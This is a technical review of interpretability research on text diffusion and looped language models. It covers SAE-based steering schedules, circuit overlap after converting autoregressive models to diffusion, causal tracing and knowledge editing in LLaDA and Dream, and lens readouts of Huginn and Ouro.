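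Zhou and colleagues call this growth "commitment", but a rising topic feature doesn't show that the topic can no longer change. Showing that would require trying to change the topic at different stages, as Tinaz and colleagues did with the layout of images. It would also help to track the same features in texts that did not turn out to be about sports, to check whether they rise in every text as words appear.

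### From a profile to a schedule

If an attribute forms during a few steps, steering at all the others may damage the text for little benefit. Zhou and colleagues therefore make the strength follow the growth of the features. They divide the trajectory into blocks and measure how much the attribute's features grow in each, counting any decline as zero. If $f_b$ is block $b$'s share of the total growth, its weight is

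$$w_b = \frac{f_b}{\max_{b'} f_{b'}}.$$

Suppose the trajectory has four blocks, we follow a single feature, and the overall strength $\alpha$ is 6:

| Block | Activation, start to end | Growth counted | Share $f_b$ | Weight $w_b$ | Strength applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 to 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.70 to 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.00 to 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
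| 4 | 0.95 to 1.05 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 1 |

At each step, the method adds the vector

$$\alpha\, w_b \sum_{j \in F} \delta_j v_j,$$

where $F$ holds the attribute's 20 features, $v_j$ is each feature's direction, and $\delta_j$ is the difference in its average activation between the two groups of texts. Nothing in the sum depends on the text being written. For a single attribute, then, this is ordinary steering with a fixed vector, and the SAE's part is to choose the vector and the schedule.

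The theory behind the schedule maximizes the total shift in an attribute for a fixed amount of damage to the text. If a small push $\alpha_t$ at step $t$ shifts the attribute by $s_t\alpha_t$ and does $\tfrac{1}{2}c_t\alpha_t^2$ of damage, then the best pushes are proportional to $s_t/c_t$. When $c_t$ is the same at every step and $s_t$ is proportional to the growth of the features, the best schedule shifts the attribute $\rho$ times as far as a constant push with the same total damage, where $\rho^2 = B\sum_b f_b^2$ for $B$ equal blocks. In the example, $\rho^2 = 4 \times 0.46 = 1.84$, so the best schedule shifts the attribute about 36% further. Nobody has measured $s_t$ or $c_t$ directly, and pushes may not have the most effect at the steps where features grow.

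### How much does the schedule help?

For each method, Zhou and colleagues tried strengths from 1 to 20 and chose the one with the highest classifier confidence that kept the text above a minimum quality. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated fluency from 1 to 5. Averaged over topic, sentiment and style, each steered separately, the results were:

| Model | Confidence, constant | Confidence, scheduled | Perplexity, unsteered | Perplexity, constant | Perplexity, scheduled | Fluency, constant | Fluency, scheduled |
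|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 89.5% | 89.1% | 46.0 | 86.3 | 59.7 | 2.06 | 2.15 |
| SEDD | 97.7% | 89.1% | 48.1 | 83.8 | 48.9 | 2.00 | 2.17 |
| LLaDA | 95.0% | 84.8% | 7.1 | 35.2 | 5.5 | 2.56 | 2.97 |
| Dream | 99.5% | 98.8% | 8.6 | 35.8 | 20.8 | 2.05 | 2.21 |

On MDLM, the schedule gives nearly the same control with much less loss of text quality. On SEDD and LLaDA, some of the improvement in quality comes from weaker steering. The selection rule also puts constant steering at a disadvantage, because it accepts lower quality for a tiny gain in confidence as long as quality stays above the minimum. For example, MDLM's sports texts under constant steering reached 99.9% confidence at a perplexity of 97, just under the limit of 100.

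Comparing the schedule with constant steering at equal strength favours the schedule, because it never pushes harder and usually pushes less. It matched or beat constant steering on quality in 97.5% of those comparisons. A fairer test matches the confidence reached, and the schedule gave better quality in 82.2% of those cases. But when Zhou and colleagues matched quality instead, the schedule reached higher confidence only 46.7% of the time. Ties near 100% confidence may explain part of this, but the result doesn't show a clear improvement.

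In LLaDA, however, the schedule made perplexity worse than constant steering did, by 8% for sentiment, 13% for topic and 20% for style, averaged over strengths from 1 to 15. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to repetitive text, which has low perplexity because it is easy to predict. The evidence supports this explanation. When they applied constant steering to several attributes at once, LLaDA's perplexity fell from 7.1 to 5.3, below that of unsteered text, while its fluency dropped from 3.56 to 2.20. In the other three models, high perplexity went with low fluency (rank correlations of −0.77 to −0.88), but in LLaDA the correlation was weakly positive, at 0.21.

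They therefore judged LLaDA by fluency and the other models by perplexity. This is reasonable for LLaDA, but the overall results depend on the choice of measure. In 22 of 28 combinations of model and attributes, the schedule gave significantly better quality than the next-best SAE method. When every model is judged by fluency, the number falls to 14, partly because many of the small models' texts receive the same rating.

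The same choice affects the test of the theory, which predicts that within a model the attributes with the most concentrated growth gain the most. The predicted order held exactly in three of the four models, but when fluency is used throughout, it holds exactly only in LLaDA. Dream had the most concentrated growth, yet gained less in perplexity than MDLM. If Dream's sampler really does nothing for 192 steps, pushes during those steps neither help nor harm, so leaving them out gains nothing.

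Comparisons with simpler steering vectors don't clearly favour SAEs either. On Dream, adding the difference between the two groups' average activations reached 95.5% confidence with a fluency of 2.96, well above the 2.21 fluency of scheduled SAE steering. On LLaDA, the same baseline reached only 52.8% confidence. But its selected strength was 19 for every attribute, almost the maximum, and the text was nearly as fluent as without steering, so stronger steering might have worked.

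Detecting an attribute well in a layer also doesn't guarantee that steering will work well there. In MDLM, a simple classifier detected sentiment slightly better in layers 8 to 11 than in layers 5 to 7, but steering moved the share of positive texts by 74 percentage points in layers 5 to 7 and only 60 in layers 9 to 11. In SEDD, steering had a larger effect in the later layers, moving the share by 91 points in layers 8 to 10 compared with 39 in layers 5 to 7.

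### Is one dictionary enough for all steps?

Zhou and colleagues use a single SAE for all steps and don't give it the diffusion time as input, like one of the image methods that *SharedSAE* reviews. To justify this, they write that feature activations vary by less than 15% across noise levels, but their detailed analysis is less favourable.

That analysis divided MDLM's activations into five groups by noise level and recalculated Cohen's $d$ for the 20 most discriminating features in each layer. For the median feature, the standard deviation of $d$ across the groups was 14% to 22% of its mean. This ratio was below 15% for only 20% to 60% of the features, depending on the layer and attribute. One sentiment feature had a $d$ of 0.007 in almost complete text and 0.170 in almost fully masked text, while another stayed between 0.087 and 0.107.

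$d$ can stay the same when a feature's activations change. Suppose a feature averages 2 on sports texts and 1 on business texts, with a spread of 1, so $d$ is 1. If both averages and the spread double at another noise level, $d$ is still 1. A stable $d$ shows that the feature separates sports from business equally well across noise levels, but not that the SAE reconstructs activations equally well or that the model uses the feature in the same way.

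One SAE per layer is evidently good enough to be useful for steering topic, sentiment and style, but whether it describes the whole trajectory well is still open. Nobody has compared it on a text diffusion model, at the same number of active features, with separate SAEs for different mask rates or with a single SAE that receives the mask rate as an input. Results from image models offer little guidance, since *DifFRACT* found that giving its transcoders the diffusion time as an input helped those for the prompt but hardly helped those for the image.

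In a masked model, the gradual change in noise level may matter less than the moment when a position receives its word, because the position's input then changes completely in one step. Wang and colleagues train one kind of SAE on positions that are still masked and another on positions that have been filled, and nothing links the features of one to those of the other. A researcher who wants to follow a position from guess to written word needs a single SAE trained on both masked and filled positions.

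## What do patching and circuit discovery find in text diffusion models?

Patching and EAP-IG work on one denoising step of a text diffusion model much as they do on an ordinary language model when the visible words are held fixed. Nearly all published results come from single steps, so researchers know much more about how these models fill a gap than about how choices at one step lead to those at the next.

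### What a converted model keeps

Dream began as Qwen2.5-7B, and a similar model, DiffuLLaMA, began as LLaMA-2-7B. Kong and colleagues ran EAP-IG on both pairs to test whether an ordinary language model's circuits survive its conversion to filling in masks. Two of their four tasks, IOI and "greater-than", need only the text to the left of the answer. In greater-than, the model names a year later than one in the prompt. The other two tasks, Countdown and semantic infilling, need more than that. In Countdown, the model writes an equation that reaches a target, such as 6 × (8 − 4) for 24, and in semantic infilling, it writes a phrase that fits the words on both sides.

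For each task, Kong and colleagues used 500 examples that both models in the pair solved. Only a fifth of the Countdown problems met that condition, so the Countdown circuits show how the models handle problems that were easy for both.

The clean and corrupted inputs have the same masks and schedule, so they differ only in their visible words. In greater-than, the corrupted prompt contains a different year. In Countdown, the target goes up by one and the source numbers change order. The method computes scores at every denoising step and combines them, using an average for greater-than. Dream takes one step on IOI, two on greater-than, three on infilling and 12 on Countdown. The IOI comparison is therefore between two networks that each run once.

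From each model, Kong and colleagues kept the 1,000 edges with the largest scores. Edge overlap is the number of edges on both lists divided by the number on either. They also computed a centre of attribution, the average layer weighted by the attribution $A_\ell$ in each layer:

$$\text{centre} = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell A_\ell}{\sum_\ell A_\ell}.$$

| Task | Edge overlap, Qwen and Dream | Centre, Qwen to Dream | Edge overlap, LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA | Centre, LLaMA-2 to DiffuLLaMA |
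|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.193 | 17.5 to 20.4 | 0.088 | 18.2 to 19.8 |
| Greater-than | 0.290 | 18.7 to 14.4 | 0.054 | 17.3 to 11.7 |
| Semantic infilling | 0.225 | 13.7 to 3.8 | 0.018 | 13.1 to 3.9 |
| Countdown | 0.008 | 16.5 to 4.8 | 0.032 | 17.1 to 5.3 |

Qwen and Dream share about 324 of their 1,000 edges on IOI, an overlap of 0.193, and about 16 on Countdown. Removing the shared IOI edges lowered accuracy to 28.1%, while removing the same number of random non-shared edges left it at 92.4%. The shared edges therefore matter, but they may not do the same job in both models. The overlap also depends on how the prompt is corrupted. When Kong and colleagues instead swapped the two names in the sentence, the IOI overlap doubled to 0.390.

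On Countdown, the important computation happens in much earlier layers in Dream than in Qwen. Kong and colleagues list each model's 30 strongest edges, and ten of Dream's run from the input into attention heads in the first layer, compared with one of Qwen's. Dream seems to start combining the numbers and the target straight away.

An ablation supports this, though the control is weak. Setting the top-ranked components in layers 2 to 8 to zero reduced Countdown accuracy from 91.2% to 35.2%. Removing the same number of random dimensions, or components in layers 16 to 24, left it at 89.4%. But damage to early layers may hurt any task (LLaDA could no longer do arithmetic after Zhong and colleagues removed its first layers), so random components from the same early layers would make a better control. It's also unclear which problems were used to measure the starting accuracy of 91.2%, since Dream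 solves 48% of the full set and both models solve all of the selected examples.

Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion preserves circuits for left-to-right tasks and reorganises them for tasks that depend on the whole sequence. The depth results fit that conclusion better than the overlaps do, because Qwen and Dream share more edges on infilling than on IOI. But the length of the answer could also explain the depth results. In both pairs, the shift towards early layers grows as the answer lengthens from one token on IOI to 12 or 13 on Countdown. Kong and colleagues varied the number of steps on two tasks and found that more steps didn't produce a larger shift, but the number of masked tokens remains a possible cause. A one-token task that depends on words to the right would separate the two explanations.

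In the same check, Dream's centre on infilling was 10.6 with two steps and 10.7 with four, but it was 3.8 in the main result, which used three. Kong and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, so the size of the infilling shift is doubtful.

The paper states that 1,000 edges are not a complete circuit. It uses this number to give every model the same budget, and it doesn't test whether those edges alone can perform the task. The depth pattern held for budgets from 50 to 1,000 edges, but the overlaps varied.

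They also compared the circuits from different denoising steps and found that more than 70% of the components stayed the same from step to step, while the edges between them changed more. They suggest that the model reroutes information among a stable set of components. Comparing two sets of prompts at the same step would show how much of the change is noise. No edge in these graphs connects one step to another.

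### Fewer specialists after conversion

Edges don't reveal what a component contributes, so Kong and colleagues applied each model's output matrix to the outputs of its 100 highest-scoring components. On IOI, several of Qwen's attention heads clearly favour first names, such as "Dan" or "Ben". Dream's most strongly aligned components are MLPs that favour words such as "Browser" and "Kremlin".

Names are more common among the top ten tokens of Dream's components (13.2%) than of Qwen's (7.9%), but Dream's components favour them less strongly. In a typical Qwen component with names in its top ten, a name gets about 2.5 times the probability of the other tokens on the list. The ratio is about 1.4 in Dream and close to 1 in DiffuLLaMA. This suggests that conversion spreads the work over more components.

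The evidence for the other tasks is weaker. On greater-than and infilling, the gap between a component's two highest logits averaged about 3 in Qwen, 0.1 in LLaMA-2, and 0.04 to 0.09 in the two diffusion models. LLaMA-2 is therefore much closer to the diffusion models than to Qwen. The lens omits normalisation, which makes components with larger outputs look more decisive. Kong and colleagues treat the readings as diagnostic and don't claim that a component directly predicts these words.

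### Copying from either side

In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) studied models small enough that they could identify what each head does. They trained masked diffusion models with one to three attention layers and no MLPs, along with ordinary language models of the same design. The task was induction, in which a model completes a repeated passage by copying from the other occurrence. Each text was a sequence of 256 random tokens written twice, with some tokens masked in one copy. The score is how much the repetition raises the log-probability of the correct token, in nats.

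One-layer models scored close to zero. Two-layer diffusion models scored 4.13 nats when the intact copy came first and 4.07 when it came second. In the first layer, one head brings in the token to the left of each position and another the token to the right. In the second layer, about four heads attend to a position with the same neighbours and copy its token into the gap.

Catruna and Radoi tested this circuit by replacing one head's output at a time with its average on texts without repetition. In one model that scored 3.59 nats, this lowered the score by 2.10 nats for the left-neighbour head and 2.11 for the right-neighbour head. The two drops add up to more than 3.59 because both heads feed the same copying step, so its contribution is counted twice, as in the network that squares its input.

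In another test, one passage matched the gap's left neighbour and a different passage matched its right neighbour. The model gave the two possible answers nearly equal probability. Removing either first-layer head shifted the prediction towards the answer that the other head supported.

Reading in both directions helps only when both sides contain something useful. The two-layer diffusion model scored 2.23 nats with only the left neighbours visible, below the ordinary model's 3.46, and 4.39 nats with both sides visible.

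These models also represent how much of the text is masked, although they are not explicitly given the noise level. After the first attention layer, a linear classifier could predict the overall share of masks from the activation at a single position. Patching the activation along the classifier's direction changed how certain the model's predictions were. Masks therefore carry information, which complicates using them to corrupt an input.

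### Corrupting a fact with noise or with masks

In causal tracing, researchers hide the subject of a fact so that the model loses the answer, then restore clean activations one site at a time. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo hid the subject by adding random noise to its token vectors. Restoring the early site at the subject's last token, mainly in the MLPs, had a weaker and more spread-out effect in LLaDA and Dream than in ordinary models, even for facts that both models in a pair recalled with equal confidence.

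Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, used the model's own mask token instead. A masked diffusion model sees partly masked text throughout its training but never sees noisy token vectors, so masks should keep it closer to its normal behaviour. The clean input masks only the answer $o$, and the corrupted input masks the subject as well. If $h_\ell^{(i)}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $i$, its indirect effect is

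$$\mathrm{IE}(\ell, i) = \frac{p\big(o \mid x_{\text{corr}},\, h_\ell^{(i)} \leftarrow h_{\ell,\text{clean}}^{(i)}\big) - p(o \mid x_{\text{corr}})}{p(o \mid x_{\text{clean}}) - p(o \mid x_{\text{corr}})}.$$

A value of 1 means that restoring this activation recovers all the lost probability. If the answer's probability is 0.8 on the clean input, 0.1 on the corrupted one and 0.45 after the patch, the effect is (0.45 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.5.

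Masking the subject also raises the share of masks in the text. If LLaDA tracks that share, as Catruna and Radoi's small models do, part of the corruption's effect is unrelated to the fact. Masking a few irrelevant words in the clean input would give both inputs the same share of masks.

Restoring different parts of LLaDA's early layers at the subject's positions gave these effects:

| Restored activations | Indirect effect |
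|---|---|
| Layer-0 attention | 0.238 |
| Layer-0 MLP | −0.015 |
| MLPs in layers 1 to 8 | 0.781 |
| Layer-0 attention and MLPs in layers 1 to 8 | 0.943 |
| Everything in layers 0 to 8 | 0.936 |

Guo and colleagues interpret this as a two-stage lookup, in which the first attention layer prepares a vector and the next eight MLPs use it to retrieve the fact. The patch inserts MLP outputs from the clean run, which were computed using that attention layer's output, so the 0.781 doesn't mean that the MLPs can do most of the retrieval without the attention layer.

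Guo and colleagues tested what the attention layer contributes by letting the subject's positions attend to only one kind of token at a time. Attending only to the words that express the relation, such as "plays for", preserved 84% of the layer's effect (with a standard error of about 18 percentage points). Attending only to other tokens of the subject preserved 21%, and attending only to the masks preserved none of it.

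Given the prompt "Lionel Messi plays for", an ordinary model processes "Messi" without access to "plays for". Its early layers can collect facts about Messi, but it has to select the team at the end of the prompt. LLaDA attends in both directions, so its first layer can merge "plays for" into the vector at "Messi", and its early MLPs receive both the name and the question. Guo and colleagues call the merged vector a factual access state. It depends on the entity, how the question is worded, and whether the entity is the subject or the object of the fact.

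With the subject hidden and the object visible, the object's position took over the same role. Dream showed the same overall pattern, with strong attention effects spread over layers 0 to 5.

### Why the late peak isn't a second lookup

Restoring one layer often has little effect, so researchers commonly restore several adjacent layers together. Guo and colleagues restored ten layers at a time in LLaDA and found that the effect at the subject's positions peaked twice, in layers 0 to 8 and in layers 18 to 25. The second peak could be mistaken for another place where the model retrieves the fact.

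They then restored one layer at a time. Only layer-0 attention stood out, and no MLP in either peak had an effect above about 0.03. A ten-layer window can therefore produce a peak by adding up many small effects. Single-layer results don't distinguish the two peaks, since the MLPs in both are weak individually, but restoring each group's MLP outputs together does. The early MLPs recovered 0.917 and the late ones only 0.207.

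A second experiment explains why the late layers looked so important. Restoring all the activations in the early layers recovered 0.946 of the lost probability, and restoring all those in the late layers recovered 1.012. Guo and colleagues then restored each group while holding the other at its corrupted values. The early group now recovered only 0.019, while the late group still recovered 1.012. The early layers therefore act through the late ones. A patch at layer 20 works whatever the earlier layers did, because it supplies a vector that already contains the retrieved fact.

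The fact stays at the subject's positions through most of the network. Between layers 25 and 28, its effect shifts to the masked position where the answer will appear. Park and Jo's late site, in the upper layers at the answer position, is part of this shift and not the artefact.

The handover also suggests a new explanation for why Zhou and colleagues, using the logit lens, found that LLaDA's final text suddenly became readable at layer 26. For factual answers at least, the content may not reach the masked position until about that layer. If so, a lens could not read the answer there at layer 15, even after correcting for the format of the activations, but a lens at the subject's position might find it.

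### Editing as a test

Knowledge editing can test such accounts. An editing method treats an MLP's second matrix as a lookup table that maps a key (the vector going in) to a value (the vector coming out). It changes the matrix so that the key for "Messi plays for" produces a value that makes the model output "Inter Miami". If the key depends on how the question is worded, an edit fitted to one wording should work less well for others.

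Guo and colleagues compared edits fitted to a single sentence frame with edits fitted to many versions in which part of the relation was masked. They also added a separate edit for the reversed question, which gives the object and asks for the subject. The scores are the percentage of questions on which the new answer became more probable than the old one:

| Edit | LLaDA, reworded | LLaDA, reversed | Dream, reworded | Dream, reversed |
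|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 22.4 | not reported | 20.3 |
| Forward only, relation visible | 73.0 | 22.5 | 88.4 | 20.1 |
| Both directions, relation visible | 65.5 | 42.0 | 87.5 | 73.0 |
| Both directions, relation partly masked | 84.6 | 63.2 | 96.3 | 83.6 |

The method helps. Most of the gain on LLaDA remained when the last two rows used the same number of versions, so the improvement doesn't come simply from more training examples.

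The results are a weaker test of the mechanism than they appear to be. A forward edit has no effect on answers to reversed questions, but that would also happen if the key contained only the entity's name, because the edit applies to a key at "Messi" and the reversed question doesn't mention Messi.

Reworded questions are the more relevant test. Guo and colleagues measured how strongly a question activates an edit, where 1 is the strength for the key used to make it. For reworded questions, the strength was 0.61 to 0.62 under all the editing methods, including the one fitted to a single sentence frame. A strength below 1 is consistent with a key that depends on wording. But fitting the edit to more versions made it more effective once activated, without making reworded questions activate it more strongly, so most of the improvement seems to come from a better value.

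Guo and colleagues found more direct evidence in a retrieval experiment, where they used the vector at an entity's position to search a collection of short factual statements. When they removed what the first attention layer had brought in from the relation words, the search still found the right entity every time, but returned one of its four relations at random. When they inserted a different relation's contribution, the search shifted towards that relation. So the relation wording reaches the entity's position through the first attention layer. The search doesn't use the model's own recall, so the experiment can't show that the MLPs depend on that wording.

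### When an edit works for only one step

Park and Jo's edits failed in a way that ordinary models don't, and the cause was the repeated steps. They adapted MEMIT, an established editing method, and fitted each edit with every token of the new answer masked. The share of successful edits then fell as answers got longer:

| Tokens in the answer | LLaMA-3 | LLaDA | LLaDA, corrected | Qwen2.5 | Dream | Dream, corrected |
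|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 92% | not needed | 100% | 97% | not needed |
| 2 | 95% | 60% | 87% | 99% | 88% | 99% |
| 3 | 92% | 33% | 76% | 97% | 47% | 90% |
| 4 | 89% | 27% | 73% | 95% | 34% | 80% |

Suppose the new answer is "Inter Miami". The edit makes the model predict both words when both are masked. But once the sampler has written "Inter", the model gets an input that the edit wasn't fitted to, and it might continue with "Milan".

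To test this explanation, Park and Jo took edits after which the model predicted every token correctly from the fully masked answer, then revealed one correct token. In LLaDA, at least one of the remaining predictions became wrong in 33% to 53% of cases, depending on answer length. The model's own earlier mistakes can't explain this, because the revealed token was correct. Their correction is to also fit the edit to answers with randomly chosen tokens already revealed. It recovers most of the loss and helped with every order of revealing tokens they tried on LLaDA.

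A patch that works at the first denoising step may fail at the third because the visible text has changed. Kong and colleagues' combined scores could hide such a difference. Park and Jo evaluated each partly revealed answer in a separate pass, so their test doesn't show how one step affects another.

### From one denoising step to another

Yao and colleagues did measure a later effect. Their traces restore a clean activation at step $k$ of a corrupted run and record how much more probable the right answer $o$ becomes at a later step $k'$:

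$$\mathrm{TIE}(k, k') = \log p(o \mid \text{patch at } k,\; x_{k'}) - \log p(o \mid x_{k'}).$$

Each score averages the effect of patching over the later steps, with less weight on distant ones. In LLaDA, the largest effects came from the residual stream in layers 8 to 19, at the second and third of eight steps. These results average only eight facts, and the last step can't be scored because no step follows it.

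Yao and colleagues also report that text diffusion models lack the early MLP site found in ordinary models. Differences in method may explain why this seems to conflict with the results of Park and Jo and of Guo and colleagues. Yao and colleagues restored one layer at a time, and single MLPs have tiny effects in Guo and colleagues' experiments too. The residual stream at layers 8 to 19 would contain whatever the early MLPs had already retrieved.

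As written, both terms of Yao and colleagues' formula use the text of the corrupted run at step $k'$. The difference between them would then always be zero, because a masked diffusion model passes only tokens from one step to the next. Their patched run chooses its own tokens, so the first term presumably uses the resulting text.

*Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that, within a step, other positions can attend to the activations at positions that stay masked, and these activations may serve as intermediate reasoning. But they disappear when the step ends, so a patch at step 5 can affect step 6 only by changing which positions the sampler fills or which tokens it writes.

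This makes tracing across steps easier in one respect, because a circuit that spans several steps must consist of circuits within steps, joined by written tokens. A researcher could patch step 5, list the tokens that change, and insert those changes one at a time into an unpatched run. If the patch changes "Tuesday" to "Monday" and also causes the model to write "morning" earlier, inserting each change separately would show which one alters the prediction at step 20. The researcher would also have to insert both together, since their combined effect may differ from the sum of their separate effects.

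Yao and colleagues copy activations from a step of the clean run into the same step of the corrupted run. Copying an activation from one denoising step into an earlier one would test whether the later step has computed something that the earlier one lacked. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on a text diffusion model. DiffusionGemma's change of answer from 9 to 8 squares would be a good test case. If copying one activation at the answer's position from the later step made the earlier step predict 8, that activation would be enough to produce the correction. If it had no effect, the correction might depend on several positions, or on words that the earlier canvas didn't yet contain. The experiment would have to hold DiffusionGemma's self-conditioning vectors fixed.

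Patching an activation from a later denoising step into an earlier one requires a position that is in the same state at both steps. In LLaDA, the position must still be masked at both, because an activation computed from a visible word could reveal the answer. The later step also has a smaller share of masked tokens. If LLaDA encodes that share, the copied activation could make the model more certain without supplying any content. Removing the direction that encodes the share would reduce this problem, as would choosing steps with nearly equal shares.

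Researchers should first measure the patch's effect on the earlier step's prediction, with the text held fixed. They can then let generation continue to see whether the change lasts, using the same recorded random noise in both runs. As a control, they can copy the same position's activation from an equally late step of an unrelated text. If that raises confidence just as much, the original patch transferred information about how late the step was rather than the answer.

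## What do lenses read inside a looped model?

An ordinary language model's output matrix often fits activations from the middle layers badly, because training applies it only after the last layer. A looped model seems to avoid this problem. Every loop ends at the same layer, so a researcher can stop after any loop and pass the state to the model's own output layers. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) argue in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* that this reading needs no approximation.

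But each loop passes its final state to the next loop, or to the output layers if the model stops there. A vector that decodes to nonsense may therefore still be in a format the next loop can use.

How well the two formats match depends on training. Huginn's training, unlike Ouro's, applied the output matrix only after the two closing layers. But it varied the number of loops randomly, averaging 32, so those layers had to handle states from many depths.

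### Two readouts of Huginn

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for hidden step-by-step reasoning in Huginn. They ran it for 16 loops and decoded the last position after every layer in two ways. One was the logit lens. The other, which they call the coda lens, first passes the state $s$ through Huginn's closing layers, $C$:

$$\mathrm{CodaLens}(s) = \mathrm{norm}\big(C(\mathrm{norm}(s))\big)\,W_U.$$

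At the end of a loop, the coda lens gives roughly what the model would have output if it had stopped there.

The test questions combined three one-digit numbers, as in (9 + 8) × 2, and the prompt asked for the answer alone. Huginn got 19% of them right. On 100 questions, Lu and colleagues tracked the rank of the token that the model finally predicted. The rank didn't improve steadily but swung up and down within every loop, and the two lenses disagreed about where it was good. These are the top five tokens for one question in the last loop:

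| Layer within the loop | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
| Fourth (last) | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

The fourth layer's output decodes to random words with one lens and to digits with the other. Lu and colleagues suggest that this layer's output has an unusual format because it feeds both the next loop and the closing layers.

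Lu and colleagues then looked for intermediate results in 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly. For 2 × 3 + 1, the intermediate result is 6 and the answer is 7. If the model worked in steps, 6 should climb the ranking before 7, but both climbed quickly in the first few loops, with the answer ahead. Around loop 6, the two swapped places in most examples, and the paper leaves the reason open. It concludes that there is little evidence of a readable hidden chain of thought, though a subtler one could exist. Without written reasoning, accuracy on school maths problems rose only from 3.1% with 4 loops to 4.9% with 32. Written reasoning raised it to 24.9%.

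This test could easily miss hidden steps. Its control token was "the", which is an unlikely answer to a sum. An unrelated digit would be a better control, because every digit should score higher once the model is about to output a digit. Lu and colleagues also read the layers that agreed best with the final prediction, which favours the answer over the intermediate result.

A value can also be present but hard to read. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, changed a single digit in a word problem and examined Ouro-1.4B's state at the end of the prompt. A classifier that compared each state with those from otherwise identical prompts identified the digit 92% to 97% of the time, while one given a single prompt at a time was right 15% to 23% of the time, where chance is 10%. Even a digit copied from the question can be this hard to find, so failing to find a computed one is weak evidence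 that it is absent.

### A linear map in place of the remaining layers

The Jacobian lens, which made DiffusionGemma's middle layers readable, replaces the layers between two points with a linear map averaged over many texts (1,000 in Wang and Reid's study). Effects that vary from text to text cancel out, so a direction survives only if it has a similar effect in most of them. In a looped model, the end point can be the end of any loop. Wang and Reid fitted these lenses to Ouro-2.6B, Huginn and, for comparison, Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary model with 64 layers.

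When Ouro was asked for the currency of the country shaped like a boot, the lens returned "boots" and "footwear" in loop 1 and "Italy", which the prompt never mentions, in loop 2. "Italy" stayed readable in the remaining loops. Easier questions took fewer loops. For the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, "Paris" was already the top token at the end of loop 1. For 47 + 38, "eighty" was readable at the end of loop 2, but the full answer settled in the middle layers only in loop 4.

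However, no linear map could carry "Italy" from the middle of loop 2 to the middle of loop 3, although the concept was present at both points. In Qwen, a map across 39 layers did carry it, even though its output was less similar overall to the real activation (a cosine similarity of 0.19, compared with 0.31 to 0.45 in Ouro). According to Wang and Reid, Ouro converts its state into a word-like format at the end of each loop, where training applied the output matrix, and the next loop converts it back in a way that no fixed linear map can reproduce.

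Results from the plain logit lens support this. At the end of loop 3, its top token matches the model's final prediction 92% of the time. 47 layers later, one layer before the end of loop 4, the match is only 71%. A layer-by-layer plot would suggest that the answer disappears and then returns, but much of the change may be in the format.

Huginn has no such conversion between loops, but a lens fitted to it works only within about two loops of its end point. With end points after loops 4, 8, 12 and 16, concepts seemed to accumulate over the loops because the later layers were closer to their end points. The trend flattened out when Wang and Reid added an end point after every loop.

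When the prompt asked for the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" was readable with a nearby end point from about the second loop onwards. But the Jacobian lens has its own blind spot, because it measures influence on the upcoming prediction and so barely detects a result that the model holds but has not yet used. Wang and Reid note that their lens cannot distinguish such a result from an absent one.

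Wang and Reid's results with the plain logit lens on Huginn also conflict with Lu and colleagues'. Wang and Reid found that the next token's probability was highest after the fourth layer of each loop, where Lu and colleagues got random words. This could be because Lu and colleagues read the last position of arithmetic prompts, while Wang and Reid averaged over every position in eight chat prompts and their replies. A difference in how the two implementations normalise the state could also explain it. Running both implementations on the same prompts would show which explanation is right.

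### How early does the model settle on a token?

Olszowiec and colleagues read eight looped models at the end of every loop, using each model's own output layers. They counted a token as decided at the first loop after which the top prediction never changed. In six of the models, 76% to 89% of the tokens in the answers were decided in loop 1. In Huginn, 33% were decided in loop 1, and it took 8 to 11 loops to reach 90%.

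Part of this difference comes from loop size. One loop of Ouro has 24 or 48 layers, while eight loops of Huginn have 32. But in Rec-OLMo, another of the eight models, most tokens are decided in loop 1, within the first 14 layers, so loop size can't be the whole explanation.

Harder maths problems made almost no difference to how often the top token changed from loop to loop. This seems to contradict Wang and Reid, who found that harder questions take more loops. The two studies measured different things, though. Olszowiec and colleagues averaged over every token, including many easy ones, while Wang and Reid followed the one concept that the answer depended on. Accuracy can change a lot while few tokens do. When Ouro-1.4B had to answer school maths problems directly, Merin found that its accuracy rose from 6.5% after one loop to 23% after four, with almost all of the gain in loop 2. (Loop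 2 also helped on benchmarks without arithmetic, so the gain doesn't prove that the model calculated an intermediate result there.)

A decided token can still be wrong. Luo and Yu (2026) also draw this distinction in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*. When Olszowiec and colleagues had the models predict the words of the prompt, an earlier loop gave the right word but the last loop didn't for 3% to 11% of the words. Versions of Ouro with extra training in reasoning predicted the prompt worse after the last loop than after the first.

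Some looped models have an exit gate, a small learned component that decides when to stop. Ouro's gate stopped three to four loops after the token was decided, in runs of six loops. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, tested whether poor stopping comes from the gate or from the states it reads. The two are hard to separate because the gate also affects training. If $q_k(x)$ is the gate's probability of stopping at loop $k$ on input $x$, and $\ell_k$ is the loss on that loop's prediction, the model learns to minimise

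$$\sum_k q_k(x)\,\ell_k(x)$$

plus a term that keeps the gate's choices near a preset distribution. The gate therefore influences which loops learn to produce good predictions.

Popescu and colleagues trained small models with up to six loops on arithmetic modulo 23. In some, they replaced $q_k(x)$ with fixed weights: 30% on loop 1, 21% on loop 2, and so on. These models had no gate, so they stopped once the top token's lead over the next was large enough. They reached 99% accuracy with about 1.5 loops on average. Models with a learned linear gate, which training pulled towards the same weights, needed 2.8 loops for 95% and never reached 98%.

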